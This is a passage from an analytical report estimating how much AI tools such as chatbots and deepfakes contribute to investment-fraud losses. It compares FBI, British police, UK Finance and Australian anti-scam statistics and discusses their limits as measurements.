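The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. Each complaint has only one crime type, so the AI-tagged complaints for all types should add up to the headline total of 22,364 complaints and $893 million, but they add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million. The FBI also gives two counts of AI-tagged complaints involving cryptocurrency, 7,623 and 8,712, so the breakdown may come from an earlier or partial version of the data. If the missing $95 million were all from investment fraud, the AI-tagged share of investment losses would be 8.4%.

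Investment complaints tagged as AI-related had an average loss of about $145,100, compared with $116,800 for the rest. The 24% gap could mean that AI helps operators take more from each victim. It could equally be a selection effect, because people who lose more may spend longer finding out what happened and write more detailed complaints, and so be more likely to mention AI.

### Why the tag can be too low or too high

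Victims can't see whether a scammer used ChatGPT to write a message. The compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI routinely used ChatGPT, yet the FBI tagged only 626 of 23,159 romance complaints (2.7%) as AI-related. The comparison is inexact because complaints about romance-baiting may be filed under investment fraud, and the romance category includes other schemes, such as calls from a supposed grandchild in trouble. But the gap is so wide that many victims must have exchanged messages with someone using an LLM and never mentioned AI in their complaints.

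Deepfakes are easier to notice, though sometimes only after the victim has invested. The City of London Police, who lead on fraud for British police forces, describe a victim who invested after seeing a celebrity video and later found warnings that it was probably AI-generated. Without those warnings, the victim might have reported losing the money to an ordinary celebrity endorsement.

The FBI says that total investment losses were far higher than the AI-tagged ones, and that this demonstrates many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. The gap can't demonstrate that, because it would be the same if the operators in the untagged cases had used no AI.

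The tag can also apply to frauds that didn't use AI. Victims might mention AI in a complaint because they were sold a nonexistent AI trading bot, joined a club called AI Wealth, or asked ChatGPT whether a platform was genuine. When an operator did use AI, the tag covers the victim's whole loss, even if the AI produced only one photograph and salespeople did everything else.

A simple formula shows how much these errors matter:

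tagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of complaints about frauds that really used AI, s is the share of those that mention it, and f is the share of all other complaints that mention AI anyway. The values of s and f below are invented.

| AI frauds whose victims mention AI (s) | Other complaints that mention AI (f) | True share needed to give 6% (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6% |
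| 50% | 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 2% | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 2% |

The tagged 6% is therefore compatible with AI playing a part in a fiftieth of investment frauds or in more than half of them.

### Losses that involve AI and losses that AI causes

Even a perfectly accurate tag would count all losses in frauds that used AI, not just the losses AI caused, because fraudsters might have taken much of the money without it.

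If AI raises a fraud's takings by 22%, as in the Ontario trial, then 22 of every 122 dollars taken, or 18%, are due to AI. Applying that share to the $632 million gives $114 million, or 1.3% of American investment-fraud losses. If every investment fraud used AI with the same effect, the figure would be about $1.56 billion. Both estimates rely on an experiment with pretend money, and both leave out frauds that AI made possible, for example by letting an operator work in a new language, where the whole loss would be due to AI.

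The FBI has no AI-tagged figures for 2023 or 2024, so nobody can calculate how fast AI-tagged losses grew. All investment losses rose by $2.08 billion in 2025. The $632 million tagged as AI-related would explain 30% of that rise if none of it would have been lost without AI and there were no comparable losses in 2024. AI's true contribution could be higher if victims often failed to recognize its use, or close to zero if the tag mostly captured sales pitches that mentioned AI.

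### Where the American growth came from

Total losses equal the number of complaints multiplied by the mean loss, so changes in each can be separated.

| Year | Investment complaints | Losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39,570 | $4.57 billion | $115,500 |
| 2024 | 47,919 | $6.57 billion | $137,100 |
| 2025 | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |

In 2024 the number of complaints rose by 21% and the mean loss by 19%, so each contributed about half of the $2 billion increase. In 2025 complaints rose by 52% while the mean loss fell by 14%. The extra complaints would have added $3.44 billion at the 2024 mean, but the lower mean reduced that increase by $1.36 billion.

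When follow-up becomes cheaper, the profit equation predicts more victims, each losing less. Publicity could produce the same pattern if it persuaded more people with modest losses to complain. The FBI also interrupted some frauds before victims had sent everything. In 2025 its Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom hadn't realised they were being defrauded, and saved them an estimated $226 million. That is too little to explain the drop in the mean loss, because adding the money back would raise the mean only to about $121,600.

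The growth looks very different when people aged 60 and over are separated from everyone else.

| | Complaints, 2024 to 2025 | Losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 and over | 9,448 to 16,926 (+79%) | $1.83 billion to $3.52 billion (+92%) | $194,100 to $207,900 (+7%) |
| Everyone else | 38,471 to 56,058 (+46%) | $4.74 billion to $5.13 billion (+8%) | $123,100 to $91,500 (−26%) |

Older people accounted for 81% of the increase in losses, and their mean loss rose. Only the younger group fits the prediction of more victims with smaller losses. However, giving an age is optional, and the second row includes the roughly 16% of people who reported investment fraud in 2025 without giving theirs. If more older people stated their age in 2025 than the year before, the table exaggerates the difference between the groups.

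There is little sign that AI-tagged fraud falls especially on older people. Across all crimes, people aged 60 and over had 39% of AI-tagged losses and 37% of losses overall.

Cryptocurrency frauds made up most of the investment total in 2025, with 61,559 complaints and $7.23 billion in losses, but they grew more slowly than other investment frauds. Cryptocurrency complaints rose by 48% and losses by 25%, which implies that complaints and losses from other investment frauds each rose by roughly 80%. The FBI counted about 1,600 complaints and $160 million in losses from fake investment clubs that year, so the clubs can explain at most 8% of the national increase, even though the FBI had reported in July that ramp-and-dump complaints were up 300%.

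### Growth before and after ChatGPT

If AI were the main cause of rising losses, one might expect them to grow faster after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The FBI's loss totals for all internet crime go back far enough to check this. Investment fraud made up 41% of the 2025 total.

| Year | Losses to all internet crime | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
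| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew by an average of 57% a year in the two years before ChatGPT's release and 27% a year in the three years after it. The annual increase in dollars still rose slightly, from about $3.1 billion to $3.5 billion.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. The earlier period included the pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom, so growth might have slowed even more after 2022 without AI. A single starting date is also crude, because convincing video and voice tools became cheap later than chatbots did. The series mainly shows that American losses were already growing before ChatGPT arrived.

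### What British victims report

In the financial year 2024/25, British police counted 193 reports in which victims identified AI as a factor, and in 2025/26 they counted 956. The losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, according to the City of London Police.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, used the same two counts in a November 2026 press release. Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*, which reproduces the release, describes all the reports as investment fraud. But the police say the reports cover every kind of fraud and cyber crime, with investment fraud as the largest group. Some came from people who believed criminals had cloned their voices to get past telephone banking security. The police collected the reports, so their description is probably right, and the number of investment fraud reports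 must then be lower than 956.

Even the full 956 is a small number. In the calendar year 2025, 34,673 people reported investment fraud, with losses of £879.8 million, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). If every AI report had concerned investment, they would have been 2.8% of the reports and 1.1% of the losses, compared with 6% and 7% in the United States. (The periods overlap by nine months.)

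The American figure is nearly seven times the British one, probably because the agencies count differently. The British figure covers reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor in the crime, while the American one covers reports with any reference to AI. Operators can use the same tools against savers in both countries, so a real difference of that size would be surprising.

The British and American data also differ on average losses. The British AI reports averaged about £10,000, well below the £28,188 that Actuarial Post gives for all investment-fraud victims in 2025/26. In the American data, AI-tagged investment complaints had above-average losses. The £10,000 average includes other crimes in which people tend to lose less, so it doesn't show that victims of AI investment fraud lose less.

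The nearly fivefold rise in British AI reports is similarly hard to interpret. If the share of affected victims who noticed AI had risen from 1% to 5%, the count would have risen fivefold even if operators had changed nothing. Report Fraud also replaced Action Fraud as the reporting service in December 2025, so about a third of the 2025/26 reports may have come through a new process, which could have affected how often people mentioned AI.

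Investment fraud as a whole grew much more slowly. The City of London Police recorded 25,843 reports and £649.1 million in losses in 2024. Reports fell 7% from 2023 while losses rose 13%, which implies that the mean loss rose about 22%. In 2025 losses grew 36%, almost entirely because more people reported fraud, while the mean loss rose only from about £25,100 to £25,400. (The police put the growth in reports at 31%, but their published counts give 34%, probably because they had revised the 2024 count.) As in the United States, larger average losses drove much or all of the growth in 2024, and more victims drove it in 2025.

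The City of London Police blame economic uncertainty, unstable markets and more convincing online platforms. They also note that reports peaked in July and September, when many people with investments check on them and discover that the investments don't exist. Someone who reports a fraud in 2025 may have sent the money in 2024 or earlier, so a sudden improvement in AI tools could take months to affect the figures.

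### How many people think they have seen AI promotions

An FCA survey (2026) found that 33% of British adults thought they had seen an AI-made investment promotion in the past year. That would be about 18 million of the country's roughly 55 million adults, compared with 956 reports to the police.

The two numbers measure different things. Most people who see a promotion don't invest, and many who lose money don't report it. The 33% is a measure of suspicion and doesn't show how many people fraud operators reached, because it includes people who mistook ordinary adverts for AI-made ones and people who saw AI-made adverts from legitimate companies.

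Suspicion of AI varies with age. According to Actuarial Post, 56% of people under 35 believed they had seen an AI-generated investment promotion. They may see more of these promotions because they spend more time on social media, or they may be quicker to suspect AI. In American complaints about all crimes, people aged 60 and over also mentioned AI less often than everyone else (1.6% of complaints against 2.4%), though the crimes they reported also differed. If older victims are less likely to suspect AI, a count based on victims' reports will miss more of the frauds against them, which are the most expensive.

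In the same survey, 62% of adults said they could identify an investment scam that used AI, but only 49% thought they could tell whether a recording of a well-known person was fake. The survey did not test whether they were right. There is reason to doubt it, because in the Ontario trial the participants who knew most about investing lost most of their advantage once AI had improved the scams.

A saver can avoid the problem by checking whether the firm is authorised, which doesn't require spotting a deepfake. Among people over 65, 73% said they would check before investing. Only 38% of those under 35 said they would, even though 74% of them were confident they could recognise an AI scam.

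### Why the banks' total is lower

Investment fraud losses reported by UK Finance, the banks' trade body, rose 40% to £221.5 million in 2025, while the number of cases rose 26%, according to Which?'s *Investment scams surge*. The police total is four times as large because it includes 2.3 times as many cases and the average loss is 1.7 times as high.

UK Finance's figures come from banks, which record payments that their own customers made and then disputed, while the police record whatever victims say they lost, by any route. Someone who buys cryptocurrency through a real exchange and then sends it to a fake platform can report the whole loss to the police, but the bank may see only a transfer to the exchange. Some victims never contact their bank, and others never go to the police. The banks' figures are better evidence of individual payments, but the police figures probably include more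 of the cryptocurrency losses.

Losses rose by 40% in the banks' figures and 36% in the police's, so the new police reporting service is unlikely to have created the increase.

Total fraud losses grew much more slowly, rising 4% in 2025 to £1.28 billion, according to UK Finance figures reported by Eastern Eye. That is an increase of about £49 million, while investment fraud alone rose by about £63 million, so losses to all other kinds of fraud must have fallen slightly. If AI made all deception cheaper, other frauds should have grown too, unless banks got better at stopping them or AI helps most with frauds that involve a long conversation.

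Official assessments of AI's role in Britain rely on judgement instead of such comparisons. The British government's National Assessment Centre (2026) considers it likely that the fraud threat increased between 2023 and 2025. It also says, based on intelligence and published sources, that criminals increasingly use generative AI and are finding ways to lower the barriers to committing fraud. Lower barriers would be consistent with more operators entering the business, but the assessment covers only the direction of change and does not estimate how much money AI adds.

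### Australia, where losses fell

Australian losses to all scams fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). The total fell by about a third in the first two years after ChatGPT's public release, while losses reported to the FBI rose by 61%. In 2025 the Australian total rose by 8%, but losses to investment scams continued to fall.

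| Type of scam | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A$945.0 million | A$837.7 million | −11% |
| Romance | A$156.8 million | A$139.9 million | −11% |
| Payment redirection | A$152.6 million | A$166.8 million | +9% |
| Phishing | A$84.5 million | A$97.6 million | +16% |
| Remote access | A$106.0 million | A$69.9 million | −34% |
| Other | A$582.3 million | A$872.1 million | +50% |

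The large "other" category makes the fall in investment losses less certain. Losses in that category grew by A$290 million, while investment losses fell by A$107 million. If 37% of the growth in "other" came from misclassified investment scams, investment losses did not fall. More than half of the "other" losses came from bank data, and the banks' data exchange changed what it provided during 2025. The National Anti-Scam Centre advises caution in comparing the exchange's results for the two years.

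Australia's totals would change less than the American and British ones if victims started reporting somewhere else. The National Anti-Scam Centre combines reports from two public reporting services, the banks, the financial regulator ASIC and a charity that supports victims of identity theft, then removes duplicates. For investment scams in 2025, it removed A$231 million, more than a fifth of the combined total.

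Small administrative changes can greatly affect the reported figures. Losses reported to ASIC rose by 45% in 2025, and the National Anti-Scam Centre says this may be due to a simpler online form and one large case with many overseas victims. The Centre's previous annual report undercounted banks' reports of scams with losses because the data exceeded a spreadsheet's row limit. These reports rose by 22% in 2025 compared with the corrected 2024 figure, but would have appeared to rise by 46% compared with the original.

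### What Australia did

The National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July 2023 to share information between government, police and companies. In 2025 it sent more than 8,400 suspicious websites for assessment, which led to the removal of over 7,500 scam addresses. It also referred more than 7,000 suspected scam links on Facebook to Meta. Like other takedown figures, these counts don't measure how much the removals cost operators.

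Rules require phone companies to block scam calls and texts, and the companies reported blocking almost 493 million scam calls and 154 million scam texts in 2025. This appears to have changed how scammers reached people. Scamwatch, the public reporting service, received 29,058 reports of first contact by text in 2025, down from 77,365 in 2024, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. Over the same year, losses in scams that began online rose by 21%. Some operators may have moved from texts to adverts and social media, where phone companies can't block them.

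The phone company TPG Telecom is also using AI against scammers. In its trial, chatbots keep scam callers talking and collect information, and they have so far taken up seven months of scammers' time. If this means continuous talk, it is about 5,100 hours. The 85 employees of the Georgian call centre in the leaked files would work that many hours in about a week and a half, so the trial would have to grow enormously to affect the industry's costs. The information the chatbots collect may be more valuable than the time they take up.

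Some measures came too late to explain the decline. In February 2025, Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework, which is to place binding duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms. But by March 2026 the government had still not designated the industries it would cover. A compulsory register of the sender names that companies use in texts was not due to start until July 2026.

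It is hard to say exactly how much even the earlier measures contributed to the fall. The National Anti-Scam Centre existed for only half of 2023, when losses were already falling. Australians may also have become more careful, or operators may have turned to other countries. Losses fell in both 2023 and 2024, which shows that they don't have to rise when AI becomes widely available, but they might have fallen further without AI.

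More people also appear to have lost money to scams in 2025, but in smaller amounts. Reports of scams with a loss rose by 11%, while the median loss reported to Scamwatch fell from A$500 to A$400. These figures cover all scams, including online shopping scams in which people lose little, so they are weak evidence about investment fraud.

### What a study of national losses would need

In 2025, investment-fraud losses rose by 32% in the United States and by 36% in British police figures, and fell by 11% in Australia. Comparing the three countries can't isolate AI's effect, because no country can serve as a comparison group without AI. Fraudsters gained access to the same tools at about the same time and could use them against savers anywhere.

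A more promising design would compare language groups within a country. Dutch- and French-speaking Belgians, for example, share a financial regulator and many banks. Far more people speak French than Dutch, so before LLMs a fraud operator would have found French speakers easier to hire. Suppose that after 2022 losses grew by 60% among Dutch speakers and 40% among French speakers. If nothing else had affected the two groups differently, AI's language skills would have raised losses among Dutch speakers by about 14% relative to French speakers (1.60 divided by 1.40).

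Even that estimate would cover only part of AI's effect, since both groups could see deepfakes and fake trading platforms. Something unrelated to AI could also produce the whole difference, such as a single large gang hiring Dutch-speaking staff or a police campaign encouraging Dutch-speaking victims to report their losses. Researchers would need several years of data from before 2022 to check that losses in the two groups had been growing at similar rates.

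Police could improve their figures more quickly by checking a random sample of a few hundred investment complaints, including some tagged as AI-related and some not. Investigators could examine the adverts, recordings and messages in each case to estimate how often victims miss AI and how often they mention it when the operator used none. They would identify deepfakes more reliably than AI-written text. For text, they would need cases in which police had also seized the operator's computers and could match the victim's messages to the software that produced them.
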